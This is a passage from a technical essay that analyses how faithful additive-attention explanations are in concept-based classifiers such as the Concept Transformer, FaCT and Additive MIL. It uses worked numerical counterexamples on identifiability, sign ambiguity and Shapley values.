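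The additive head avoids this danger. Only a linear map and a softmax come after the relevance scores, so an unnatural score has no dormant pathway to activate, and the formula gives the exact effect of any change. Zeroing a score therefore meets Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition, but it has a problem with validity. The figure of 0.24 is the correct value of the formula with one term deleted, but it is not a prediction of what the classifier would output for a photograph in which the concept received no attention.

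Training may have prepared the classifier for having some attention weights set to zero. The code that Rigotti and colleagues print has a default attention dropout of 0.1. Dropout normally sets each weight to zero with a probability of 0.1 during training and enlarges the rest by a ninth, so the weights no longer sum to one. This would regularly remove a whole-image concept from a head, because the concept has only one weight there, but it would almost never remove a part-level concept, which has a weight for every patch. The validity problem is therefore more serious for part-level concepts, which are the large majority in the bird classifier.

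### Why a higher score can come with a lower probability

Rigotti and colleagues prove the correlation claim in one sentence. They observe that the same inequality applies to smaller changes, so the probability of the preferred class rises and falls with γ_c, and they conclude that the two must correlate positively. But the inequality holds only while the other relevance scores stay fixed, and when the classifier runs, a rise in one score always comes with a fall in others.

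Two concepts with weights of (1, 0) and (5, 0) for classes A and B are enough to disprove the claim. A is the preferred class for both. In one image, their relevance scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so the score for A is 0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6, the score for B is 0, and the probability of A is 0.99. In another image, the relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score for A is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and its probability is 0.80. The first concept is more relevant in the second image, but the probability of its preferred class is lower. With only these two concepts, the same is true of any two images whose relevance scores differ, so the correlation between the first concept's relevance and the probability of A is negative in every such set of images.

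The reason is easiest to see with two classes, A and B. Concept c's margin, m_c, is its weight for A minus its weight for B. The logarithm of the odds between A and B is then Σ_c γ_c m_c, which is a weighted average of the margins because the relevance scores γ_c are positive and sum to one. Giving a concept more attention pulls the average towards that concept's margin. In the first image, the average is 4.6 and the first concept's margin is 1, so more attention to that concept pulls the average down, even though the concept favours A. More attention to a concept raises the probability of A only if the concept favours A more strongly than the concepts from which it takes attention.

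This could easily happen with a bird classifier. Suppose "black wing" is weak evidence for the scarlet tanager and "red belly" is strong evidence. In a photograph taken from behind, the wings fill more of the picture and the belly is out of sight. Attention to "black wing" goes up, and the classifier becomes less confident that the bird is a scarlet tanager.

Replacing softmax with scores that vary independently would not fix the proof, because the inequality applies when only one score differs, and a correlation is taken across images in which everything may differ. Take three concepts with margins of 5, 4 and −5 in favour of A. If the relevance scores change from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the first concept's score doubles, but the probability of A falls from 0.96 to 0.11. The first concept has the largest margin in favour of A, but most of the attention is now on the third,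 which counts against A. The same could happen in a model whose scores have no fixed total, if photographs that show more of the first concept also tend to show more of the third.

Many concepts in a trained classifier probably correlate positively with their preferred class. In the digit task, for example, attention to "7" should be high mainly for images of a 7, which the classifier usually labels as odd. But confirming this would require measurements on each particular model and dataset. Rigotti and colleagues present the correlation as a mathematical guarantee and do not report measuring it.

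The claim has another problem in Hong and Pavlic's variant, where the concept weights vary with the image, so a concept's preferred class can differ from one photograph to the next. The zeroing claim still holds for each photograph separately, but a correlation across photographs has to be measured against the probability of a single class.

Rigotti and colleagues also state that the correlation claim satisfies the technical definition of faithfulness in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). However, that definition involves a different correlation, between each feature's relevance score and how much removing the feature lowers the predicted class's probability. Removal is simpler in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model because its coefficients have no fixed total, so setting one to zero breaks no constraint.

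Proposition 1 does not guarantee this correlation either. If the concepts with weights of (1, 0) and (5, 0) have relevance scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of A is 0.90. Zeroing the first concept lowers it to 0.82, and zeroing the second lowers it to 0.67. The second concept has the larger effect, although it receives less than half as much attention. Ranking the concepts by their contributions, 0.7 and 1.5, matches the order of these effects, but ranking them by relevance score alone does not.

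Serrano and Smith's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Their text classifiers also had a linear layer straight after the last attention step. They ranked items by importance in several ways and, for each ranking, removed items in order until the classifier changed its decision. In 10 of 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test texts. A linear final layer therefore did not make the attention weights a reliable ranking. The vectors that attention multiplied still mattered, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues for transformers in general.

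### What averaging over heads hides

Proposition 1 describes a Concept Transformer with one attention head. With several heads, a concept can support one class in one head and a different class in another. The printed code returns attention averaged across heads, which can hide which class the concept supported.

Suppose a classifier has two heads, two classes and two concepts. Concept 1 has weights of (3, 0) for classes A and B in the first head and (0, 1) in the second. Concept 2 has zero weight in both heads, so it takes up attention but contributes nothing.

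| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1's attention, first head | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Concept 1's attention, second head | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Concept 1's average attention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept 1's contribution to A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Concept 1's contribution to B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of A | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Concept 2 also has an average attention of 0.5 in both images. A user who saw only the averages would get the same explanation for two images that the classifier puts in different classes.

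Even the zeroing claim fails for averaged attention. Averaged over the heads, concept 1's weights are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A appears to be its preferred class. But in the second image, setting concept 1's attention to zero in both heads raises the probability of A from 0.35 to 0.50. Averaged attention would determine the contributions if each concept had the same weights in every head, but nothing in the architecture or the training loss requires this.

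The same problem arises in language models. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that two heads with identical attention can add entirely different information to a model's output. They score a head by multiplying its attention by the effect of the attended vector on the score of the correct answer, which is the same kind of product as a contribution in the Concept Transformer. To test the scores, they disabled the 50 top-ranked heads of Qwen3-8B on questions about a long text. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero. When they ranked the heads by attention alone and kept the rest of the method the same, it fell to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling the top 20 heads did more damage when they were ranked by attention alone.

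Cunningham and Muça Cirone also note that ordinary attention weights sum to one within each head, regardless of the head's share of the combined output. A weight of 0.9 in a head with small value vectors can therefore matter less than a weight of 0.1 in a head with large ones. For this reason, their contribution weights for several heads sum to one over all heads and positions together.

In fairness to Rigotti and colleagues, none of this makes the model's contributions inexact. Cutting the output matrix into one block per head turns the layer's output into an exact sum of separate head outputs, as *TPA* (2025) sets out for language models. In the Concept Transformer, concept c's exact contribution to the score of class i is

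Σ_h γ_c^h(x) (β_c^h)_i

where h runs over the heads. In a language model, later layers may process what a head has added, so a product of this kind measures only the head's direct effect. In the Concept Transformer it is the whole effect on the class score.

The zeroing claim also holds for each pair of a head and a concept. Each pair has its own relevance score and preferred class, so the same proof applies. The proof still requires the other scores to stay fixed, which the softmax in that head does not allow.

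A user can get these contributions by removing the two lines of the printed code that average the attention. The result is one number for each concept and class, so it is no longer than the table for a single head. For the two images above, concept 1 favoured A by 2.6 in the first and B by 0.6 in the second.

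## Whether different attention weights could give the same prediction

A Concept Transformer's contributions add up exactly to its class scores, but different contributions might have led to the same prediction. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights for text classifiers and found them. Linear algebra shows when alternatives must exist, and it applies to several tasks used to test the Concept Transformer.

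*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls the attention weights for a given input identifiable if the attention head's output uniquely determines them. Otherwise, different weights can produce the same output, so the weights cannot be recovered from the output and the value vectors.

### More items than independent value vectors

Suppose three items have values of −1, 1 and 3 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.4. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 also give 0.4.

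Suppose there are N items whose value vectors have d dimensions. A change in the attention weights must sum to zero, which is one condition, and must leave all d coordinates of the output unchanged, which adds d more. When N is greater than d + 1, at least N − d − 1 independent directions of change satisfy all these conditions. The new weights must also be positive. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. If one item already has nearly all the attention, there may be little room for a larger step.

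Each head of the language model BERT has 64-dimensional value vectors. For a text of 128 tokens, the attention weights in every head can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) prove the same result and point out that value vectors would need about a million dimensions to distinguish all attention patterns over a million tokens. They also restricted Qwen3.5-27B to the 2% of its context that received the most attention, and its scores on retrieval, mathematics and coding tasks stayed within two points. Very different weights can thus give nearly the same results, although this test kept the top-ranked tokens in place.

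Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. Short query and key vectors limit which patterns are possible across a whole text. For each film review in a sample, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but the head's 64-dimensional keys could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention is more identifiable than the earlier proof implies, but still not unique. Their alternatives changed the attention of every token at random, so the test does not rule out more selective changes.

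### Effective attention and its negative weights

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example with values of −1, 1 and 3, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about −0.04, 0.04 and 0.11. This removes the ambiguity, but the weights can no longer be read as shares of a whole, because the item with the most attention now has a negative weight and the weights sum to 0.11 rather than 1. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, note that an effective attention weight can also exceed one.

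The two kinds of attention can lead to quite different interpretations of a model. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found them identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and less correlated the longer the text beyond that. Sun and Marasović compared them on five language tasks. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes, usually a sign of attention to separator tokens, fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. On film-review sentences, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

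Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to keep the weights unique while making them sum to one. Their "efficient attention" removes only those changes to the weights that sum to zero and leave the output unchanged. Both sets of weights in the example then become 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, which sum to one apart from rounding. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. With the same three values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their proof is sound for two weights. It reduces larger cases to smaller ones by eliminating the last weight, but the argument requires weights that sum to one, and the remaining weights no longer do.

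### Counting the free directions in an additive head

In a Concept Transformer, the items are the C concepts, and what matters is the probabilities of the n classes. The probabilities stay the same exactly when every class score changes by the same amount. For a single head, a change δ_c in the relevance scores must therefore satisfy

Σ_c δ_c = 0 and Σ_c δ_c [(β_c)_i − (β_c)_1] = 0 for i = 2, …, n

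These are n linear conditions on C numbers, so when C exceeds n, the numbers can vary in at least C − n independent directions and still meet the conditions. The odd-and-even task has ten digit concepts and two classes, so it has at least eight such directions.

Suppose every odd digit has concept weights of 4 for "odd" and 0 for "even", and every even digit has the reverse. For an image of a 7, the relevance scores are 0.8 for "7", 0.1 for "9" and 0.1 for "8". The class scores are 3.6 and 0.4, so the probability of "odd" is 0.96. If "7" and "9" swap scores, the probability is still 0.96, but the explanation is now that the digit is odd because it is a 9. The prediction depends only on the total attention to odd digits. Attention can move among the five odd digits in four independent ways and among the five even digits in four more, which accounts for all eight directions.

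Different attention scores can give the same prediction even if the concept weights are unequal. If "9" had a weight of 5 for "odd" instead of 4, scores of 0.95 for "7", 0.04 for "9" and 0.01 for "8" would give the same probability as scores of 0.05, 0.84 and 0.11. The extra attention to "8" offsets the greater weight of "9".

Rigotti and colleagues used several heads in their experiments, which leaves more ways to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. Each head adds C scores but only one condition, that its scores sum to one, so h heads leave at least h(C − 1) − (n − 1) free directions. The bird classifier has two modules, and each module's heads have their own sums. The table gives this minimum for four tasks, including aPY, the dataset of everyday objects.

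| Task | Concepts | Classes | Free directions, one head | Free directions, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even digits | 10 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| aPY | 64 | 32 | 32 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 groups | 100 | 20 | 80 | 179 |
| Bird species | 95 + 13 | 200 | none guaranteed | 13 |

With one head per module, the bird classifier has more classes than concepts, and its predictions may determine the relevance scores uniquely. Different relevance scores can give the same predictions if each module has two heads.

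The attention weights of individual patches are even less constrained, because the class scores depend only on averages over patches. If two patches swap all their attention weights, no relevance score changes. The contributions can therefore be exactly the same whether the map shows "black wing" on the bird's wing or on the sky.

The remedies for ordinary transformers help little in an additive head. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest wider value vectors, which kept attention identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens in their classifier without reducing accuracy. But an additive head's output matrix reduces values of any width to n class scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest smaller keys. Their standard classifier did better on film reviews with one-dimensional keys (88.4% accuracy) than with 64-dimensional ones (80.3%). But with one-dimensional keys, at most two of the ten digit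 concepts, those with the largest and smallest keys, could ever receive the most attention.

Efficient attention gives a unique but unhelpful answer for the image of the 7. It divides the 0.9 of attention on odd digits equally, giving each of them 0.18, and gives each even digit 0.02. The parity prediction does not depend on which odd digit received the attention, so the method removes that information, and the explanation no longer identifies the digit as a 7.

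### The sign of a contribution

The concept weights are ambiguous too, even when the relevance scores are fixed. Adding the same number to one concept's weights for all classes changes every class score by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change. In the three-concept example, concept 1 has a relevance score of 0.6 and weights of 2, 0 and −1, so it contributes 1.2 to class A. Subtracting 3 from each weight changes the weights to −1, −3 and −4 and the contribution to A to −0.6. The probabilities are still 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10.

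"Concept 1 supports A" and "concept 1 counts against A" can therefore both describe the same predictions. Either way, concept 1 favours A over B by 1.2, and zeroing it has the same effect on the probabilities. But its contribution to a single class has no fixed sign, and the value of that contribution depends partly on the random initialization. Plain gradient descent never changes the average of the output matrix's columns over the classes, because the gradients of the classification loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero.

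Comparing contributions with gradients does not determine the sign of a contribution. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all class scores can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. In the Concept Transformer, the gradient of a class score with respect to a relevance score is the concept weight, so it has the same ambiguity.

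Subtracting a concept's average weight over all classes from its weight for one class gives a meaningful sign, if the average counts each class in proportion to its probability. *ECSEL* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for a classifier built from explicit equations: a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class exceeds its average effect. In the example, concept 2 has an average weight of 1.58 but a weight of only 1 for A, so zeroing the concept raised the probability of A.

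*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly the raw numbers can mislead. It plots six three-class models with one feature, whose curves variously rise, fall and oscillate even though all six models make identical predictions. The paper's fix is to add the same function to every class's curve for a given feature, chosen so that a class's curve rises where its probability rises on average. This leaves the predictions unchanged, and it also works on multinomial logistic regression, the form of the Concept Transformer's final step.

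Choosing one class as a baseline and setting its contributions to zero also removes the ambiguity, but the result is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues modelled 2011 US births, with survival and 11 categories of death as the classes. Relative to survival, the risk of nearly every cause of death seemed to fall as birthweight rose. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the causes did not differ more. After the repair, the model's curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents. For birds, a baseline species would likewise give correct odds against that species, but would not show whether each probability rises or falls.

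*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) avoids the shared softmax by copying a trained classifier's final layer and retraining the copy to give a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so a common shift would change its outputs. Oh and Noh used the copy to draw heatmaps of the evidence, then tested each heatmap by multiplying the photograph by it and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50 network, using the copy reduced the average fall for one kind of heatmap from 44.2% to 13.9%. Results with an older network, VGG-16, were mixed. The explanation also fails Madsen and colleagues' nativeness condition, because the original layer still makes the prediction.

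### What class labels cannot settle

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that an explanation need not be the only possible one. This applies here too, since if one digit classifier attends to "7" and another to "9", each explanation can be faithful to its own classifier. The reply is right about the contributions, which are exact in both classifiers.

Building a classifier to add up concept contributions does not make every claim based on its attention weights true. Naim and Asher hold that a faithful explanation should support the counterfactual that different weights would have given a different prediction. In the digit example, this counterfactual is true if attention moves from "7" to "8" and false if it moves from "7" to "9". The explanation correctly describes what the classifier did, but the prediction did not require attention to "7" in particular.

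Training on class labels alone therefore cannot single out one explanation. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a simple example from a related kind of model, which recognises concepts and then applies a fixed logical rule. If the label says only that two handwritten digits add up to 10, nine pairs fit equally well, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which training does identify both the concepts and the layer that turns them into predictions. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several countermeasures combined.

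Rigotti and colleagues' results on aPY fit this account. Accuracy was 61.2% both without the explanation loss and with the loss at its strongest setting, while the mean squared error between the attention weights and the annotations fell from 0.246 to 0.060. The two classifiers may have disagreed on some photographs, but we cannot tell from their accuracy which one's attention was closer to the annotations.

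The ambiguity can extend to all images at once. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that a softmax classifier's probabilities stay the same when its features are mixed and the class weights are adjusted to compensate. A numerical check with 100 random mixtures found differences no larger than rounding error. Suppose a classifier uses two concepts, and each concept's margin is its weight for class A minus its weight for class B. The margins are 4 and 0. A second classifier gives each concept 90% of its old relevance score plus 10% of the other's, and has margins of 4.5 and −0.5. The two classifiers agree on every image, but the second concept is neutral in one and counts against A in the other. So the margins are meaningful for a particular trained classifier, but its predictions do not determine them.

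Two recent papers reach more favourable conclusions by studying a layer's outputs over many inputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that these outputs determine the matrices that produce the attention weights, once heads that attend identically are merged. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) gives conditions under which this holds for several layers, although the query and key matrices can't be determined separately. Both results apply to attention whose inputs are known, but in a Concept Transformer the encoder that produces the queries is trained together with the head. A different encoder could send queries that swap the attention weights on "7" and "9" for every image without changing any parity prediction.

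Class labels cannot distinguish between attention patterns that give a photograph the same probabilities, but annotations can. For fixed concept weights, exactly one of these patterns is closest to the photograph's annotation, because the explanation loss is a squared distance. A few annotations may be enough. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, one labelled image of each digit resolves the ambiguity. But the additive head itself does not ensure that attention on a new photograph will follow the pattern learned from annotated ones.

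How much the remaining freedom matters has to be tested, and the answer may be a matter of degree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that classing explanations as either faithful or unfaithful sets a potentially unrealistic standard, and they propose grading them instead. For an additive head, it would be useful to measure how much the contributions vary between classifiers that differ only in their random starting points. Rigotti and colleagues repeated the aPY experiments with six random seeds for the data, but they report accuracy and losses, not whether the classifiers explained the same photograph in the same way.

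## Other classifiers built so that contributions add up

Several other classifiers compute each class score as an exact sum of contributions. In some, as in the Concept Transformer, the coefficient that multiplies a concept's score is the same for every input. In others, a network computes new coefficients for each input, so a user learns much less from the exact sum.

A model that computes f(x) = x² can be written in the additive form θ(x)·x, where the coefficient θ(x) equals x. At x = 3, the coefficient is 3 and the contribution is 9, which equals the output. In a linear model, a coefficient of 3 would mean that the output rises by 3 when x goes from 3 to 4. Here the output rises by 7, from 9 to 16, because the coefficient also rises. The mismatch remains for smaller steps, since the slope of x² at 3 is 6, twice the coefficient.

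Any function can be written in a form like this, because the coefficients θ(x) = f(x) x / ‖x‖² give θ(x)·x = f(x) for every nonzero input vector x. With several inputs, many other coefficients also work. For example, the product x₁x₂ is 6 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3. Coefficients of 3 and 0 credit all 6 points to x₁, coefficients of 0 and 2 credit them all to x₂, and coefficients of 1.5 and 1 credit 3 points to each. All three sums are exact, although setting either input to zero removes all 6 points. So when coefficients depend on the input, an exact sum is informative only if something else restricts the coefficients.

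### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed such a restriction in 2018. They started from linear regression, which they consider interpretable because its inputs are real measurements, each coefficient gives the size and direction of an input's effect, and the terms add up without interacting. They then replaced the inputs with concepts and let a neural network compute the coefficients:

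f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) h_i(x)

Here h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θ_i(x) is its coefficient, which has one entry per class in a classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that without further constraints this model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they require a self-explaining model to have five properties.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The function that combines the products θ_i(x) h_i(x) is monotone and has a separate term for each concept. A plain sum qualifies. |
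| P2 | The output never falls when one of the products rises. |
| P3 | Close to any input, the change in the coefficients is at most L times the change in the concept scores, for some number L. |
| P4 | The concept scores are an interpretable description of the input. |
| P5 | There are few concepts. |

These properties allow x². If x is itself interpretable, h(x) = x and θ(x) = x satisfy all five, with L = 1. P3 requires only that some L exists near each input, with no upper limit. A model can therefore meet the definition even when its coefficient, here x, is half the true slope, 2x.

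The penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add to the classification loss is stricter:

‖∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x) ∇h_i(x)‖

The gradient ∇f(x) describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The sum describes how it would change if the coefficients stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference is Σ_i h_i(x) ∇θ_i(x), the part of the change caused by changes in the coefficients. For x² at x = 3, the penalty is 6 − 3 = 3. In a Concept Transformer, with the relevance scores as the concepts, the penalty would be zero everywhere because the coefficients are constant.

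A multiplier sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy, so some movement usually remains after training. The penalty concerns small changes around one input and does not show what happens when a concept disappears altogether. Even a penalty of zero cannot separate concepts that always change together. If h₁(x) and h₂(x) both equal x, coefficients of 5 and −4 give f(x) = x with no penalty, and so do coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. The second concept can therefore count for or against the output, depending on which pair the model learns.

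If experts have not supplied a list of concepts, the network learns its own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train the concept scores so that a decoder can rebuild the input from them, and keep the scores sparse to discourage overlap between concepts. Users see each concept represented by the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits with only a few concepts, one concept responded to diagonal strokes, which occur mainly in 7s.

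### Concept vectors computed from the image

Hong, Park and Pavlic's Concept-Centric Transformer has coefficients that depend on the input, but no penalty on how much they change with it. The model represents each concept with a vector, called a slot, that it updates for each image. In each round of updates, a softmax divides each image patch's attention among the slots. The model then computes an attention-weighted average of the patches for each slot, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous content. After the last round, a second attention step uses the patches as queries and the slots as keys and values.

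The remaining arithmetic is the same as in the Concept Transformer, except that the concept weight for class i is v(slot_c)·o_i, and the slot depends on the image. Suppose "black wing" has a relevance score of 0.3 in two photographs. If its weight for the scarlet tanager is 2 in one and −1 in the other, it contributes 0.6 in the first and −0.3 in the second. A user therefore cannot tell from one photograph how the concept will affect the class score in another.

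A slot can draw on every patch, so its concept weights can carry information about anything in the photograph, including the species. The training loss does little to prevent this. It combines a classification loss with an explanation loss and a sparsity loss, which rewards concentrating attention on few concepts, and these last two both act on the attention weights. Annotations can therefore train where the model attends for "black wing" without restricting the numbers that multiply that attention.

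The formula that Hong, Park and Pavlic print for the second attention step is an extreme case. It applies softmax across the patches instead of the concepts, which would give every concept the same relevance score in every image. The concept weights would then have to contain all the information. Yet the class scores would still be exact sums, and zeroing a concept would still lower the probability of its preferred class, as Proposition 1 requires. The formula is probably a slip, because one version of their model picked out the right concept for 80.3% of CIFAR-100 images, which requires unequal scores.

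### B-cos layers and FaCT

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use a network whose own layers supply the coefficients. An ordinary layer takes the dot product of its input with each weight vector, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function. A B-cos layer has no bias. It scales each weight vector to length one, giving ŵ, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between ŵ and the input:

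output = (ŵ·x) |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

Grouping the cosine factor with ŵ turns a B-cos unit's output into w̃(x)·x, a linear function whose weights depend on the input. Each B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input by an input-dependent matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W̃(x), so the whole network's output is exactly W̃(x) times x.

To obtain concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers. This small network re-expresses the features at each image position as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. In FaCT the dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, which serve as the concepts, and in most versions only 16 or 32 can be active at one position. If U holds the concept activations and V the dictionary, the autoencoder rebuilds the features as VU. The remaining layers receive only these rebuilt features, so the score of class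 i is

s_i = W̃_i(VU) VU = Σ_k (contribution of concept k)

The contribution of concept k is its activation times its entry in the row vector W̃_i(VU)V, summed over image positions. A concept's activation is likewise a sum of contributions from pixels, because the autoencoder's encoder also has no bias and the layers below it are B-cos layers. A user can therefore see which pixels contribute to a concept's activation and how much that concept adds to a class score. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

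FaCT has no biases in these layers because a bias would add a term that belongs to no concept. However, a few concepts in early layers seem to add a similar constant term. They were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average feature vector. The explanation still lists them as concepts.

FaCT's coefficients depend on the concept activations, so it has the same problem as x². A single B-cos unit with two inputs shows this. Let ŵ be (1, 0), B be 2 and the input be (3, 4), which has length 5. The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The input-dependent weights are 0.6 and 0, so the contributions are 1.8 and 0.

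| Input | Output predicted from the weights 0.6 and 0 | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (4, 4) | 2.4 | 2.83 |
| (3, 0) | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The second input contributes zero, but removing it raises the output by 1.2 because it had been turning the input vector away from ŵ, which lowered the cosine. The table also shows that the unit's contributions understate the effect of raising the first input from 3 to 4.

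The same unit's output can be split exactly in another way. Multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to it gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 because doubling both inputs doubles the output. For the second input, −1.15 predicts the effect of removal much better than zero does. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether FaCT's own contributions predict the effect of removal well. In deletion tests on ImageNet, they did better than the two measures that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared them with.

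Adding the concept layer to two convolutional networks and a vision transformer reduced accuracy modestly, by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on the CUB bird photographs. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds with the layer and 104 seconds without it. The baselines were B-cos networks, so these comparisons don't include any accuracy lost by replacing an ordinary network's layers with B-cos layers.

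Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train the autoencoder on a finished B-cos network whose weights they keep fixed. The nativeness condition of Madsen and colleagues excludes detectors trained afterwards on a network's features. FaCT still meets the condition because the rebuilt features replace the originals in the computation. The explanation is therefore native to the combined model and describes the original network only as far as the two behave alike.

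All classes in a FaCT model share one set of concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. One model classified a photograph of a basketball game as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, while others contributed to only one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues express each contribution as a percentage of the positive contributions to its class. Because the two classes have different totals, these percentages do not show which score a shared concept raised more, but subtracting the raw contributions would.

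### Adding up scores for patches of a pathology slide

A scanned slide of human tissue can contain billions of pixels, and often only the slide as a whole has a label, such as a type of cancer. Multiple instance learning handles this by cutting the slide into patches, treating the patches as a bag and learning to predict the bag's label. The usual version with attention computes a feature vector f(x_i) and an attention weight α_i for each patch, where softmax makes the weights sum to one over the patches. It then scores the weighted sum:

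s = ψ(Σ_i α_i f(x_i))

Here ψ is a small nonlinear network. Researchers commonly show the weights α_i as a heatmap over the slide. In 2022, Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, identified four faults in these heatmaps, using the example of a classifier that sorts slides into benign, suspicious and malignant:

- A high weight means only that the final network may need the patch. Healthy tissue in a malignant slide can have a high weight because it helps to tell the classes apart.
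- The weights have no sign. Benign tissue that resembles cancer may be strong evidence against malignancy, but it appears on the heatmap just as a tumour does.
- Each patch has one weight for all the classes, so the heatmap does not show which class the patch supports.
- Patches interact inside ψ. Two tumour patches with moderate weights may together be enough to make the slide malignant.

Their remedy is to score each patch before adding:

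s = Σ_i ψ(α_i f(x_i))

Every patch has a positive or negative score for each class, and the patch scores add up to the class score. One fixed function ψ scores every patch, and a patch's score depends on the other patches only through its attention weight, so the design has no coefficients that vary freely with the input.

The change also limits what the final layer can compute. Suppose two patches each supply 0.6 and ψ passes on only the part of a number above 1. Adding the patches before applying ψ gives 0.2, but applying ψ to each patch before adding gives 0. The new final layer cannot use evidence that exists only in the combination of two patches, unless the attention step supplies it.

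This seems to matter little in practice. Javed and colleagues tested the design on 966 slides of kidney cancer, 1,002 of lung cancer and 396 for detecting the spread of breast cancer. They report that it performed about as well as or better than ordinary attention models, and suggest that where it did better, the constraint had reduced overfitting. The same change works for other models that pool patches, including TransMIL, a transformer that was then the most accurate on these datasets.

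The sum is exact for a bag, but a slide usually has several bags. The kidney dataset has about 16,000 bags for 966 slides, and a majority vote among a slide's bags decides the slide's label. The vote is not additive, so no list of patch contributions adds up to the slide's label. For the heatmaps, Javed and colleagues also map each contribution to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as neutral. These values preserve the sign and order of the contributions but no longer add up to the class score.

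### Whether patch contributions are Shapley values

Javed and colleagues also state a theorem that a patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value. This quantity from game theory is the average change in the score when the patch joins the bag, across all possible orders of joining. Computing it usually takes an impractical number of model runs, so an exact shortcut would be valuable.

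The theorem holds if the attention weights stay at their full-bag values and an absent patch counts as zero. Adding a patch then changes the score by that patch's contribution, no matter which other patches are present. But the model computes attention with a softmax over the patches in the bag, so removing a patch and rerunning the model makes the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

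For example, a bag might have two patches, one tumour and one blank, with the same attention before softmax and a linear ψ. With all the attention, the tumour patch would score 4 and the blank patch would score 0.

| Patches in the bag | Attention weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and blank | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Tumour only | 1 | 4 |
| Blank only | 1 | 0 |
| None | none | 0 |

In the full bag, the tumour patch contributes 2 and the blank patch contributes 0. The tumour patch raises the score by 4 if it joins first and by 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. The blank patch provides no evidence, but it reduces the attention on the tumour patch. It therefore changes the score by 0 if it joins first and by −2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −1. The contributions are not proportional to the Shapley values.

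One might expect the effect to disappear in a bag of a thousand patches, where each has only a small weight. It does not. Let g_i be the score that patch i would give with all the attention, so that with a linear ψ it contributes α_i g_i. Removing the patch and running the model again lowers the class score s by

α_i (g_i − s) / (1 − α_i)

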